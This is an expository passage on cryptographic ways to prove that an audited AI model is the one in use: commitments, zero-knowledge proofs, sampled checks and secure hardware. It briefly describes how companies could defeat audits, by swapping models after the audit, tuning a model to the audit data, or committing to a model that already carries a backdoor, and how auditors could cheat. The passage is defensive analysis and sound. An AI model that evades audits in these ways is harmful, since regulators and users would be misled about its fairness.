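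A company can still give honest answers during the audit and use a different model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and stricter limits reduce the scope for such a switch but do not eliminate it.

### Proving that the audited model is in use

Cryptography can prevent the switch. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but in practice the developer cannot find a second model that matches it. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which a regulator tests the model and signs such a code. Customers then accept a decision only if a cryptographic protocol confirms that it came from the signed model. The protocol does this without revealing the model to the customer or the customer's data to the company.

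A developer can also prove facts about a secret model with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prove a limit on the gap between two groups' average outputs. It calculates the limit from the model's weights and summary facts about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, while an earlier method needed several minutes for one with 130. The limit is reliable only if the summary facts are accurate, and it may be much larger than the true gap.

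Proving that a committed model produced a particular answer takes more computation, because the developer has to do it for every answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter language model with an established system called zkLLM. Proving is quickly getting faster. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the method in *Sable* (2026) takes roughly 0.02 seconds per token, or 20 seconds for a thousand tokens. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though partly because of better hardware. Sable's proof also fixes every rounding step, so it describes the calculation as the computer carries it out. Unlike zkLLM, it does not yet keep the weights secret.

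Schemes that need less computation provide less certainty. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the company commit to its model and justify only a random sample of its answers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) relies on secure hardware, which signs a statement linking the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the answer. Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

All these methods establish which model produced an answer, but not whether the audit was sound. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could tune a model to look fair on those data alone. The auditor may also be dishonest, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a proof of correct calculation does not show that the auditor entered the model's real answers. If the model already has a backdoor when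 the company commits to it, the commitment only ensures that the model stays the same, including the backdoor.

Cryptography cannot correct the specification either. Even if the developers of the American care-management algorithm had proved that every hospital used exactly the model they had committed to, Black patients would still have received lower scores than equally sick White patients.
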